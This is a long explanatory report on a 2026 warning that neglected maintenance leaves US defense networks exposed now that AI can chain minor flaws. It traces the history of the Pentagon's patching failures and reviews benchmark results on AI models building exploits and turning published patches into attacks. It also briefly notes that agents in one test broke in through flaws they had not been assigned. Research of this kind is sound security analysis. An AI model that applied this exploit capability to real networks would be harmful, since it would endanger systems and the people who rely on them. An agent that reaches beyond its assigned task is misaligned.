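# The September 2026 warning that AI exposes decades of neglected maintenance on Pentagon networks

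## Who defends the Pentagon's networks, and the terms needed to follow the warning

On 10 September 2026, Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who runs and defends the US Department of Defense's shared computer networks, told a conference in Washington that the military had put off maintaining those networks for three decades. According to DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*, Stanton said artificial intelligence (AI) had made the neglect more dangerous because an attacker can now use AI to combine flaws that look insignificant individually.

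### One general, two organizations

Stanton directs the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which builds and runs the networks the whole Department of Defense shares. He also commands the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command (DCDC), the joint military command that defends the Department's networks, including the many DISA does not run. The administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, so "DoW" in recent official documents means the same as "DoD" in older ones.

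The official biography, the Department of War's *Lieutenant General Paul T. Stanton*, puts DISA's workforce at more than 20,000 service members, civilians and contractors. They provide communications to the president, the secretary, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commanders of forces around the world. DISA is a "combat support agency", which means it has duties in war as well as in peacetime. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Enterprise Security and Information Technology Operations* (2026) records Stanton explaining those duties to senators in March 2026, while the United States was fighting Iran. Staff from DISA and DCDC met every day to work out which parts of the network were still running and how to route traffic around the rest. Much of the work involved locating terminals, getting them to the right place and deciding whether to lease another circuit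 at short notice.

The DoD Cyber Defense Command (DCDC) is much newer. According to a history it publishes, the Department's network defense at first centered on compliance inspections, and individual organizations decided whether, how and when to make changes such as updates and patches. In November 2014 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered a single headquarters to be created to direct the work. It opened in January 2015 as the Joint Force Headquarters–Department of Defense Information Network, or JFHQ-DODIN, and reached full operational capability three years later.

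On 28 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised this headquarters to a "sub-unified command" and gave it its current name (Mavica, 2025, *JFHQ-DODIN elevated to subordinate unified command; renamed DoD Cyber Defense Command*). Congress had directed the change in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. A sub-unified command is a standing command that draws on more than one armed service and is under one of the military's top-level commands, in this case US Cyber Command.

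Cyber Command is responsible for the military's offensive and defensive operations in cyberspace. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each supply it with forces through their own cyber components, and two sub-unified commands conduct continuing operations. One is DCDC, and the other is the Cyber National Mission Force, which defends the country at large against hostile hackers.

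Officials gave a mostly organizational reason for the promotion. Leslie Beavers, then the Department's principal deputy chief information officer, called the split between offensive and defensive cyber operations "not ideal", according to MeriTalk's *DoD Elevates Cyber Defense Arm to Sub-Unified Command*. According to Mavica, Stanton wanted defenders to be able to find an enemy and then hand over smoothly to the people who attack back. Outside analysts in Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM elevates defensive office in ‘net positive’ for cybersecurity mission* (2025) thought the new status could give defense a bureaucratic boost.

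DCDC works through 45 "areas of operations", each under a commander or director from a service, a combatant command or an agency. These leaders remain accountable for their parts of the network, and the promotion did not make DCDC the owner of the machines it defends. The DoD Cyber Defense Command's *About DCDC* explains that DCDC has "directive authority", which means it can order the people in charge of all 45 areas to act against a threat or a flaw, and check that they have done so.

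The boundaries between the areas follow the wiring of the network and often don't match the chain of command. As a result, no part of the Department controls all of the network its mission depends on, according to JFHQ-DODIN's *Understanding DoDIN Boundaries, DAOs, and Sectors* (2024). A geographic combatant command, which runs operations in one region of the world, controls about ten percent. The services, other commands and many agencies control the rest. Such a command could maintain all of its own computers perfectly and still rely on a neglected machine that belongs to someone else.

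The Department's chief information officer, a civilian, sets policy for information technology and cybersecurity. Kirsten Davies, who had recently taken the post when she testified beside Stanton in March 2026, told senators that she oversees DISA and the National Security Agency's cybersecurity directorate. Stanton therefore works within Davies's policy as head of DISA and under Cyber Command as head of DCDC. The military departments also have their own chief information officers. Senator Jacky Rosen defended that arrangement at the hearing, saying it lets each organization fit technology to its needs. Davies replied that she was finding varying levels of competence among them. Control has since become somewhat more centralized. In June 2026, Davies ordered the combatant commands to move their information technology to DISA, according to Bennet (2026), *DOW CIO Kirsten Davies Mandates Combatant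 Command IT Asset Transition to DISA*.

Stanton (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, told the Senate subcommittee that putting one officer over both DISA and DCDC leaves "no daylight between the builder, the operator, and the defender". When DISA installs something new, DCDC knows about it and can adjust the defenses. The two jobs sometimes conflict, and Vergun (2025), in *DOD Information Leader Describes Network as Critical Weapons System*, reported Stanton's view that the organizations keep distinct responsibilities but support one another to balance performance against security. Because Stanton leads the builders as well as the defenders, any blame the September warning places on the builders for postponed maintenance falls on an organization he runs, although most of the three decades he criticized had passed before he arrived.

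Stanton was an infantry officer before he moved to the Army's cyber branch in 2015. He graduated from the military academy at West Point in 1995 and led soldiers in the initial invasion of Iraq. He has three degrees in computer science, including a doctorate from Johns Hopkins University. He later commanded the Army's Cyber Protection Brigade, served as deputy director of operations at Cyber Command, and headed the Army's Cyber Center of Excellence from 2021 to 2024. He took over DISA and JFHQ-DODIN in October 2024 and still held both posts in late November 2026, when *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) covered another of his speeches.

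Stanton draws on his infantry years when he talks about networks. He told a 2025 conference that nobody plans an armored attack without planning where the tanks will refuel, and that commanders should think about data the same way. Villasana (2025), in *DISA director urges cyber professionals to embrace warfighting mindset at HammerCon 2025*, quotes him calling the network a weapon system that troops must train to use. The September argument about maintenance extends that comparison.

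### What the network consists of

The Defense Department network is really thousands of networks. Its official name is the Department of Defense Information Network, or DODIN, which the administration has changed to DoWIN. It covers everything the Department uses to store, process and move digital information, whether the Department owns the equipment or leases it, and it carries payroll and the accounts of military grocery stores as well as orders to weapons. JFHQ-DODIN's *What is the DoDIN and Why is It So Special?* (2024) gives the official figures:

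| Part of the network | Official figure, December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Networked and cloud environments, classified and unclassified | over 15,000 |
| Computers | 4 million |
| Endpoints | more than 3.2 million |
| Mobile devices | 145,000 |
| Internet (IP) addresses | over 34 billion |

These numbers give only a sense of scale. An endpoint is a device at the edge of a network, such as a laptop or a printer, so adding the counts of endpoints and computers would presumably count some devices twice. The addresses are labels available for devices, and there are far more of them than devices.

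The most important division among the Department's networks is by classification. Ordinary business, from email to supply orders, travels over NIPRNet, the unclassified network, which connects to the public internet. Information classified up to secret travels over SIPRNet, which the Department keeps separate from the internet. DISA carries this traffic over long distances on the Defense Information Systems Network, a global backbone of undersea cables, land fiber and satellite links. Traffic between the Department's networks and the public internet must pass through a limited number of guarded gateways called internet access points, where DCDC blocks attacks and monitors incoming traffic.

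The armed services also run large networks of their own for their bases, ships, aircraft and offices. Smaller defense agencies have had their own networks too, which DISA is now merging into one called DODNet. Other networks are secret and serve a single mission. Commanders have traditionally had these built from scratch for each operation, which Stanton told the senators can take months. Each has had its own equipment and settings, and so has needed its own upkeep.

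The Department also uses commercial cloud services, renting computing power and storage from private companies, mainly through a shared arrangement called the Joint Warfighting Cloud Contract. In March 2026, Davies said that when she was new to the job she had found "contracts everywhere". She expected the next version of the shared contract to help Stanton's defenders because the Department would then know where all of its cloud computing was. That implies that it did not entirely know in early 2026, which is a problem for maintenance as much as for defense because nobody can update a system that is missing from the inventory.

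Units in the field, at the far end of the networks, use radios, satellite terminals and portable servers. Their connections are intermittent, and their commanders may accept risks in battle that nobody would accept at headquarters. Harper reported that under Stanton's proposal for SIPRNet, an Army corps commander could let doubtful data into the corps's own part of the network, but the data would have to pass through a security device before it reached anyone else's.

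### The vocabulary of flaws and repairs

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker can use, whether or not anyone ever tries. Even a program with no coding mistakes is vulnerable if nobody has changed its factory password.

Organizations learn of more vulnerabilities than they can fix at once, so they rank them. A *severity rating* expresses how much harm a flaw could do and how easily an attacker could use it. The most common scale runs from 0 to 10, with "critical" starting at 9. Much of Stanton's argument is based on a limitation of these ratings, which is that they describe each flaw by itself.

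*Chaining* means combining several flaws, each minor alone, into one serious attack. For example, an attacker might collect user names from a page that reveals them, guess a password because a setting allows unlimited attempts, and then use a flaw in an old program to gain an administrator's powers. An organization that repairs only its critical flaws may leave all three of these in place.

A *patch* is a software update that removes a vulnerability, and it protects a system only after it is installed. Some vulnerabilities need a different remedy, such as a changed setting. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, Stanton described the interval that defenders have to shorten as running from the discovery of a vulnerability, through the change to the code, to the point when the remedy has reached the Department's entire network. He said his own team could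 not shorten it without industry.

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that has no fix when it becomes known or is first used. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to repair it. Until the maker releases a fix, even users who install every patch promptly are exposed. Some people call any newly discovered flaw without a patch a zero-day, even if a friendly researcher found it and told only the maker. Others use the word only for flaws that attackers used before a patch existed, which gives a much smaller count. Any claim about how fast the number of zero-days is growing therefore depends on which sense the speaker means.

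*Sustainment* is the military term for keeping equipment maintained, updated and ready after it has been bought, like changing the oil and replacing the tires on a family car. Stanton's example, in MeriTalk's report of the September speech, was upgrading an operating system when a newer version comes out. Such upgrades matter for security because makers eventually stop writing patches for old versions. *Technical debt* is the accumulated cost of upgrades and repairs that an organization has put off. A homeowner who postpones a roof repair for ten years saves money each year, but then has to pay for the roof and the rotten beams under it.

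*Zero trust* is a network design that checks every user, device and request, and divides the network into small zones so that a break-in to one does not open the others. Older networks had most of their defenses at the outer edge, so an intruder who got past them could often move about freely. DISA's version of zero trust is called Thunderdome. It does not remove vulnerabilities, and it is hard to set up. Villasana quotes Stanton's warning that people who configure it wrongly wrap themselves in "a false blanket of confidence".

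An *AI agent* is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. A chatbot asked for a recipe replies with text, while an agent with the right access could also check a list of what is in the cupboard, order the missing ingredients and book the delivery. An agent looking for a way into a network can run a scan, read the result, write a small program to test a suspected flaw, and try something else if the test fails. Stanton sometimes calls such systems "SI", short for "super intelligence", which Harper identifies as the administration's preferred name for AI.

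## How maintenance was put off, from the 1990s to 2025

Stanton's three decades begin at about the time the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, first reported how easily outsiders could get into military computers. According to GAO's *Information Security* (1996), hackers may have attacked the Department's computers as many as 250,000 times in 1995, and the number of attacks was doubling each year. GAO put the success rate at 65 percent, based on tests in which DISA attacked the Department's own machines about 38,000 times over several years. The people running the machines noticed only about 4 percent of the successful test break-ins. GAO also found that training for administrators was "haphazard" and short of resources.

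### Warnings and repairs, 1997 to 2022

In June 1997 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which hackers from the National Security Agency played a hostile state. The team used only techniques and software that anyone could find on the internet, and most of the networks' defenders did not know an exercise was under way. Within days the team had broken into military networks, including those of the command responsible for the Pacific, often needing only a weak password to get in.

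Real intruders did much the same in February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Investigators traced the break-ins, which became known as Solar Sunrise, to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them, though officials had feared that Iraq was responsible. The three had used a known flaw in Solaris, Sun Microsystems' operating system. Sun had already issued a patch, but many military administrators had not installed it. The same year, investigators uncovered Moonlight Maze, a much longer campaign that they traced to Russia. Its intruders had been copying unclassified military and scientific files since at least 1996.

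In 1996 GAO warned that attackers were leaving hidden "back doors" for later use, and that authorized users could exploit the same flaws as the attackers to commit fraud. In December 1998 the Department set up a small joint task force, a distant predecessor of DCDC, to defend its networks. The Department also began issuing numbered alerts about serious flaws, and a 1999 policy required organizations to acknowledge each alert and report whether they had complied. On paper this was a maintenance system, but GAO's *DOD Information Security* reported that serious weaknesses continued in 1999.

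The classified networks seemed safer because the Department kept them apart from the internet. In 2008 somebody plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and a malicious program copied itself onto both unclassified and classified networks. It spread through a Windows feature that automatically ran software from newly inserted drives. The Department spent more than a year cleaning it up, in an operation called Buckshot Yankee, and banned flash drives until early 2010. The infection also helped persuade the Pentagon to create Cyber Command. The ban closed one route into the networks, but the Department still had to apply any fix across thousands of separately run systems.

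The Joint Information Environment, which the Joint Chiefs endorsed in 2012, was a plan to merge the services' separate data centers, networks and defenses into shared ones. It centered on the Joint Regional Security Stacks, racks of firewalls and monitoring equipment at regional sites. Traffic from many bases would pass through one stack, so the bases could retire their own security equipment. If the plan had worked, administrators would have had far fewer devices to update, and defenders could have monitored activity across the services' networks.

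In 2019 the Department's inspector general found that the stacks were not meeting their objectives and that DISA was having difficulty training people to operate them. Officials expected the project to cost $1.7 billion more than they had first projected, according to Defense Daily's *Joint Regional Security Stacks Program Failing To Meet Operational Outcomes*. The Pentagon's operational testers had already advised the Department to stop installing stacks until defenders could use them to catch realistic attacks.

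The Joint Information Environment struggled partly because it was a collection of projects belonging to different organizations, with no single manager or budget. GAO found in 2016 that the Department could not say what it would cost in total. The regional stacks, which guard the edge of a network, also became less useful as data moved to commercial clouds and staff worked from home. In 2021 the Department decided to phase the stacks out in favor of zero trust. The larger plan faded with them, after the services had spent most of a decade on the consolidation without finishing it.

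The Pentagon was also slow to replace old operating systems in these years. Microsoft stopped issuing routine patches for Windows XP in April 2014. The following year the Navy agreed to pay Microsoft $9.1 million to keep supplying them, because about 100,000 Navy computers still ran XP or other expired products. A spokesman said the Navy relied on older applications that would not run without those products. In February 2016 Defense Secretary Ash Carter ordered the whole Department to move to Windows 10 within about a year. The services missed the deadline and were still converting machines in 2018. Microsoft ended routine support for Windows 10 in October 2025, so the last machines to be converted needed another upgrade after only about seven years.

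A presidential order of May 2021 required the Department to adopt zero trust, the most recent of these repairs, and Congress then demanded a strategy and implementation plans, according to GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025). The Department published the strategy in November 2022 and set the end of fiscal 2027 as the deadline. By early 2025, DISA's Thunderdome had met all 152 of the Department's zero trust requirements, according to DISA's *Partnerships power progress* (2025), and a Navy cloud system called Flank Speed had also reached the more advanced of the two official levels. But DISA runs only one of the network's 45 areas of operations. Its deputy director, Christopher Barnhurst, said that each of the 45 "represents a potential vector of attack for an adversary".

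### Why an upgrade gets postponed

Officials kept ordering upgrades, and organizations kept putting them off, usually for reasons that made sense within each organization. Suppose a supply depot orders spare parts through a program that runs on a server with an old operating system, and the operating system's maker releases a new version.

Congress gives the Department separate funds for developing equipment, buying it and running it. Routine upkeep usually comes out of the running costs, where it competes with fuel, training and repairs. A new aircraft has a program office, a manufacturer and members of Congress to argue for it, while a depot's server has no such supporters. Since the server still works, nobody notices at first when its upgrade is put off for a year.

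Michael Horowitz, who directs the defense program at the Council on Foreign Relations, has said that the Department long treated network security as an afterthought and diverted money to higher-profile projects, according to Raw Story's *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026). Program managers agree about the money, at least. When GAO asked the offices behind 24 large IT programs what made software development and cybersecurity difficult, they most often named budget constraints:

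| Difficulty | Programs that named it, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Budget constraints | 14 |
| Changing customer requirements | 11 |
| Rapidly evolving cybersecurity requirements | 9 |
| Technical problems with software, including commercial products | 7 |
| Turnover of leaders and staff | 6 |

Still, the Department was spending a great deal on old systems throughout this period. In December 2020 the Navy acknowledged that it had wasted billions of dollars sustaining redundant and obsolete IT, according to GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2026). An organization that cannot afford to replace a system will keep paying to run it, and may pay more each year as parts and expertise become scarce. More money for upkeep would not necessarily have reduced the backlog, because some of it would have gone to systems that the Department needed to retire.

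Even if the depot gets its money, the ordering program may not run on the new operating system. The company that wrote it may have closed, or the programmers who understood it may have retired. Somebody has to test the program and repair or replace it if it fails. Other systems may also take data from it. The accounting office, for example, might depend on a file the program produces every night in a format nobody has written down, so a routine update becomes a project that several offices are responsible for.

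The Department has repeatedly had trouble shutting down old systems. Katherine Arrington, who was doing the job of chief information officer, told the House Armed Services Committee that the obstacles included the difficulty of moving data, systems' dependence on one another, and inconsistent laws, regulations and policies (*Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence Posture of Department of Defense*, 2025). The Navy had ended at least 11 old systems while consolidating its financial systems and reported saving more than $100 million, but GAO counted at least 111 changes to its plans, including at least 49 schedule delays.

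Next, the depot has to switch the server off for a while. Its commander knows that units will not get their parts that day, and may not get them that week if the upgrade goes wrong. The benefit is protection from an attack that might never come, or might come through some other machine. Because the networks are connected, much of the danger from the unpatched server also falls on other commands, so refusing the downtime may be reasonable for the depot but bad for the Department.

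Stanton faces a similar choice. He told the September conference that he could not accept an AI agent changing a setting he did not understand, because the change might cut off an infantryman's radio during a fight, DefenseScoop reported. A patch installed by a human administrator can have the same effect. The Department needs a faster way to make changes, but a general order to install every patch at once would put operations at risk.

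Running networks separately multiplies the work. A company that issues one standard laptop model can test an update on a few machines and then send it to everyone. The depot's server may have different settings from those at every other depot, so a successful test elsewhere proves little. The depot may not even control the server, because the Department divides responsibility for its networks. If so, it has to ask another organization, with its own budget and priorities, to do the work.

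Finally, the security approval process, which exists to keep insecure systems off the network, can help to keep old systems in use. Before a system may operate under the Department's Risk Management Framework, its owner documents its protections, an assessor checks them, and a senior official must decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. A major change can reopen the review, which gives the owner a reason to leave the system as it is. Arrington told the House committee that the framework was slow, consumed too many resources and was "no longer sufficient". Some of the programs that GAO surveyed were asking their leaders to reduce delays caused by needing two types of authorization.

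If the depot cannot repair a known flaw in time, it can write a "plan of action and milestones", which lists the flaw, the intended remedy and a target date. An official may let the system keep running in the meantime. Such plans are sensible when a repair takes time, but they also allow a flaw to remain for years if the target date is repeatedly postponed. Stanton has criticized the Department for continuing to rely on them, according to ExecutiveGov. He wants commanders to treat the listed flaws as deferred maintenance and to answer for the operational risk.

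Each postponement makes the next one more likely. If a depot skips two versions of an operating system, its eventual upgrade might break more programs, and will require a longer outage and cost more. Once the maker stops supporting the old version, the Department may also have to pay for special patches, as the Navy did with Windows XP.

### What GAO examined

GAO has published many reviews of the Department's computer security. Most looked at something narrower than the condition of its networks, though people often cite them as if they all described it.

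The best known is GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), which concerns weapons that were still under development, such as aircraft, ships and missiles. The auditors read reports of security tests from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed officials from nine deliberately chosen weapons programs, which they did not treat as a representative sample. The Department's own testers had "routinely" found flaws that could stop a weapon from carrying out its mission. They took control of systems with fairly simple tools, often because of poor passwords or unencrypted communications, and mostly without anyone noticing. In one test, a two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day, according to OODA Loop's *GAO Vulnerabilities Plague Entire Generation of U.S. Weapons Systems* (2018).

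The 2018 review describes a program that left known flaws unfixed. An earlier assessment had found 20 vulnerabilities in its system, and when testers returned, the program had corrected only one. The testers used the same flaws to take control again. Program officials said they had worked out a solution but that, for some reason, nobody had put it in place, and they blamed a contractor's error.

GAO cautioned that a flaw found during development might be gone by the time troops received the weapon. But the Department had not tested every program, and its tests did not imitate the full range of attackers, so GAO thought the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total.

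The 2018 review also complicates Stanton's comparison between well-kept weapons and neglected networks. GAO thought the Department had concentrated its cybersecurity work on networks and neglected the weapons. Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018) quoted GAO's judgment that the Department probably had "an entire generation of systems" designed without enough thought about cybersecurity. Both criticisms can be right, because Stanton was talking about upkeep, and the military has well-established routines for servicing a tank's engine but had no comparable routine for its software. The weapons also connect to the Department's networks, so an intruder in either may be able to reach the other. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had warned in 2013 that "the adversary is in our networks".

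GAO's April 2020 review of "cyber hygiene" is closer to Stanton's subject. The term covers routine protective chores such as installing patches and replacing weak passwords. In 2015 the Department had drawn up 17 tasks for removing preventable vulnerabilities from its networks. Its chief information officer was responsible for ten and had not completed four, although the deputy secretary had wanted nearly all of them done by the end of fiscal 2018. Nobody could tell the auditors whether the other seven were complete, because the Department had not made anyone responsible for reporting on them. A companion plan to improve the Department's cybersecurity culture had 11 tasks, most due in 2016, and seven were still unfinished.

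The missing information is perhaps the more serious finding, because the Department cannot sensibly choose what to repair next if it does not know which repairs its organizations have made. Five years later, in 2025, the auditors repeated their recommendation that the Department monitor how far its organizations had adopted the practices that block common methods of attack, MeriTalk reported.

In its June 2025 review of 24 Pentagon IT programs, GAO found that two had no approved cybersecurity strategy as of March 2025. One planned to have a strategy by December 2025, and the other had not set a date. The count had fallen from ten in 2022 to six in 2023 and 2024, so the Department was improving in this area. An approved strategy may still be a poor one, though, and the auditors did not evaluate the strategies of the other 22 programs. News reports turned to the review after Stanton's speech.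 Raw Story correctly reported that four programs lacked plans for stronger defenses, but it overstated GAO's other finding by saying that two had "no cybersecurity risk strategy at all."

The four programs without "plans for stronger defenses" specifically lacked plans for zero trust. Officials said one of them was relying on a larger organization's strategy. Another six had plans but had not started, and 14 were implementing zero trust to varying extents. Of the 24 programs, 23 reported carrying out some kind of cybersecurity assessment.

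These 24 programs are large business systems that handle things like health records, pay, contracts and spare parts, and they are only part of the Defense Department network. The Department planned to spend $10.9 billion on them over three years, while it requested $64.1 billion for all IT and cyber activities in fiscal 2025. If the spending was spread evenly, the programs accounted for about 6 percent of a year's total. The review is good evidence that some important programs are behind on security planning, but it doesn't show how many computers are unpatched or how old the Department's routers and servers are.

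In September 2026, less than three weeks after the speech, GAO published another report on the Department's business systems, *Fraud Risks in Defense IT Systems Are Costing Taxpayers Billions*. It covers 18 systems and is mostly about fraud. GAO reported that the Department had not assessed the risk of fraud in five of the systems and did not know whether it had done so in three more. Fraud could affect network security if a dishonest contractor supplied substandard software or left out protections that the contract requires. The findings do not resolve any questions about deferred maintenance.

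### Did the networks go thirty years without an upgrade?

The Pentagon made major upgrades to its equipment during this period, although Raw Story's account of the speech said its systems had gone "without major upgrades for nearly 30 years". The Department moved its office computers to Windows 10, which was released in 2015. It built the regional security stacks and then began replacing them. It also adopted commercial cloud services and, by Arrington's count, retired 115 business systems in fiscal 2024 alone. GAO describes the Department as having worked to modernize its IT for "more than 3 decades".

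A few systems came close to the literal claim. GAO reported in 2016 that a system for coordinating the country's nuclear forces still ran on a 1970s IBM computer and used eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force replaced the disks in 2019. This extreme case is not a very good example of the danger Stanton had in mind, because a machine that old has no connection to the internet.

Stanton said that over three decades "we have postponed and deferred the sustainment and maintenance of our systems". MeriTalk reported nearly the same words. An organization can defer maintenance while regularly buying new equipment, so his statement doesn't show how old any of the machines are.

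There is good evidence of this habit. Administrators had left a known flaw unpatched in 1998, the Navy was paying for expired software in 2015, and in 2020 the Department could not say whether it had finished its own list of basic repairs. The modernization of its business systems has been on GAO's list of high-risk government programs since 1995, as GAO (2026) noted in a review of the Department's travel systems, one of which the Department had abandoned. Officials had been ordering patches since the late 1990s, so Stanton is less fair to his predecessors when he suggests that the military simply failed to think of networks as something to maintain. They struggled to get the orders carried out on thousands of separately run systems, and to find out afterwards which systems had been patched.

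The size of the resulting backlog is unclear. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022, Congress ordered an independent study of technical debt in the Department's software, but there seems to be no official estimate of the debt across the Department's networks. The billions that the Navy admitted wasting and the $1.7 billion in extra costs for the regional stacks came from particular failures, and their sum would not be the cost of catching up. The Department also does not publish how many of its machines lack patches or how many plans of action and milestones are still open, so outsiders cannot tell whether the backlog was growing or shrinking in the years before AI made it more dangerous.

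## How AI made minor flaws dangerous, 2025 to summer 2026

Defenders used to concentrate on critical vulnerabilities, Stanton told the September conference, according to DefenseScoop. This made sense for a long time, mainly because skilled attackers were scarce.

### Fixing the worst flaws first

Suppose the supply depot's administrators know of 200 flaws on their machines and can repair 40 a month. They repair the critical flaws first, then the serious ones, and run out of time before the minor ones. By the next month there are new critical flaws, so they put off the minor ones again. The administrators are doing their jobs properly, but some minor flaws may go unrepaired for years.

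Attackers were short of time too. To use a vulnerability, they need an *exploit*, a program or procedure that turns the flaw into access or control. Writing one could take an expert weeks, and there were few such experts, so they tended to work on the flaws that offered the most. Combining minor flaws took even longer, because somebody had to study each one and work out whether it fitted with the others. An intelligence service might make that effort for an important target, but a criminal could usually find an easier victim, so minor flaws were fairly safe.

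The same shortage made slow patching tolerable. A patch reveals the flaw it repairs, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program, but working out an exploit from the change used to take a long time. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples. WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers around the world in 2017, appeared 59 days after Microsoft issued the relevant patch. Of 25 flaws the security company Mandiant analyzed in 2020, 16 took attackers a month or more to exploit. An organization that patched within three weeks would have been in time for those 16, though perhaps not for the other nine.

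Software makers also took the shortage into account. Microsoft's security notices include forecasts of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and administrators can use them to decide which fixes can wait. Xiao and colleagues point out that Microsoft calibrated these forecasts to human researchers.

### Why combinations favor software

If a network has 50 minor flaws and an attack needs three of them, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. That is 50 × 49 × 48 ÷ 6, with the division by six because the same three flaws can be listed in six different orders.

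An expert who needed ten minutes to decide whether a set was worth pursuing would take nearly 3,300 hours to check the whole list, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. A hundred copies of a program working at the same speed would finish in about 33 hours. Nearly all of the sets would be useless, perhaps because the flaws are on machines that cannot reach each other or two of the flaws give the attacker the same thing, but the attacker needs only one set that works.

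Postponing repairs quickly makes this worse. If the backlog grows from 50 minor flaws to 100, the number of possible sets of three rises to 161,700, more than eight times as many. Repairing any ten of the original 50 leaves 9,880 sets, about half. These are counts of possible combinations, not working attacks, and repairing one flaw that many attacks depend on could do more good than repairing ten others. Still, the arithmetic is a reason to repair minor flaws even when each looks harmless.

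In practice nobody would examine every combination of flaws, because a good human attacker or a capable AI model can quickly dismiss most of them. Older scanning programs could check thousands of machines for known flaws but were poor at judging whether one flaw would help an attacker use another. AI models can make some of those judgments, and an attacker can run many copies of a model at once.

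### Finding flaws and fitting them together

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested it. They gave the model an isolated copy of a program and a short request to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a mistake might be, and ran the program to check. To search a large program, the researchers had the model rank the files by how likely they were to contain flaws, then assigned different files to different copies.

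About a thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw, which OpenBSD has since patched. It depended on two mistakes, one normally harmless and the other in code that normally could not run. Together they allowed an outsider to crash a machine running OpenBSD.

The Linux results are stronger evidence of chaining. A single flaw in an operating system's core often allows only one forbidden action, such as reading or writing protected memory, and modern defenses make either of limited use alone. The model built nearly a dozen working exploits, each combining two, three or sometimes four flaws, that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. In another test, the researchers gave it a list of 100 known Linux flaws and asked which looked exploitable. It chose 40, and more than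 half of its attempts to exploit those succeeded.

These attacks started from an account on the machine. The model also found Linux flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but Linux's several layers of defense kept it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. An attacker would therefore have needed another way in, such as a stolen password.

The model also reduced the skill an attacker needs. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely and had a working exploit the next morning.

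### From a patch to an attack

In June 2026 Xiao and colleagues measured how quickly AI could turn a published patch into an exploit. They used *N-days*, flaws that the maker has disclosed and patched but that remain on machines where nobody has installed the patch. These matter more than zero-days to an organization with a maintenance backlog, because it could have removed them by installing the patches.

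The researchers gave Mythos Preview 18 patches for part of the Firefox browser, and it produced eight working exploits. Windows was harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code, so the model had to compare the finished programs before and after each of 21 patches. It crashed the system through 18 of the flaws, the first time within 31 minutes, and developed eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control. These Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each in computing charges. The slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

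By comparison, Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of an organization's machines and forces them to restart on the eleventh day. A depot that must test the patch with its ordering program and then wait for permission to switch off the server will take longer.

Microsoft had forecast that attackers were less likely or unlikely to exploit 14 of the 21 Windows flaws. The model caused a crash through 13 of those 14. Crashing a machine is much easier than controlling it, so the crashes don't prove the 13 forecasts wrong. But the model gained full control through at least one flaw that Microsoft had rated "unlikely", and an administrator who relied on that rating might have patched that flaw last.

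An intruder with a working exploit still has to find suitable targets, get the exploit onto them and avoid detection. All of the Windows exploits also required an account on the machine, so they would be useful as the second or third step in an attack, after a lesser flaw had let the attacker in.

### Tests by universities

Anthropic tested its own model in these experiments, and it has a commercial interest in the model appearing powerful. Universities have also designed tests, but they needed the companies' help to run some of them.

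*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collected 898 real vulnerabilities in widely used software. For each one, it gave an AI agent a description, an input that triggered the flaw, and two hours to develop an exploit that could run its own code. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120. The next best model exploited 54, and the others no more than 15 each.

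The researchers had switched off standard protections for those runs, such as one that shuffles the positions of programs in memory so that attackers cannot predict them. When they switched the protections on and repeated the successful attempts, Mythos Preview still succeeded with 45 and GPT-5.5 with 21, about 5 percent and 2 percent of the original 898. The protections stopped most of the attacks, which is encouraging for an organization that keeps its systems up to date, but old operating systems often lack newer protections of this kind or have weaker versions.

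One of the flaws looked almost harmless because, in the public version of the program, the input that triggered it caused only an ordinary error message. GPT-5.4 worked out how to use the underlying mistake to read memory that should have been off limits, and eventually to run its own code, but it failed when the researchers restored the protections. Someone rating the flaw by its visible effect would probably have given it a low priority, which might have been reasonable with the protections on.

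The agents also found flaws that the researchers had not given them and broke in through those instead, Mythos Preview in 69 cases and GPT-5.5 in 90. Wang and colleagues left these cases out of the main scores, but a real attacker could use any flaw that worked.

ExploitBench, a separate test from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, used 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Mythos Preview gained complete control of that part through 21 of them, and no other model in the same set-up gained it through any, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. They wrote that the best models of February 2026 could barely develop exploits even with most defenses off, so the improvement had taken only a few months.

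### Simulated networks

After exploiting a flaw, an intruder who wants to take over a network still has to move from machine to machine, collecting passwords and permissions, and may make many wrong turns. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, builds simulated company networks to measure how well AI models can do this.

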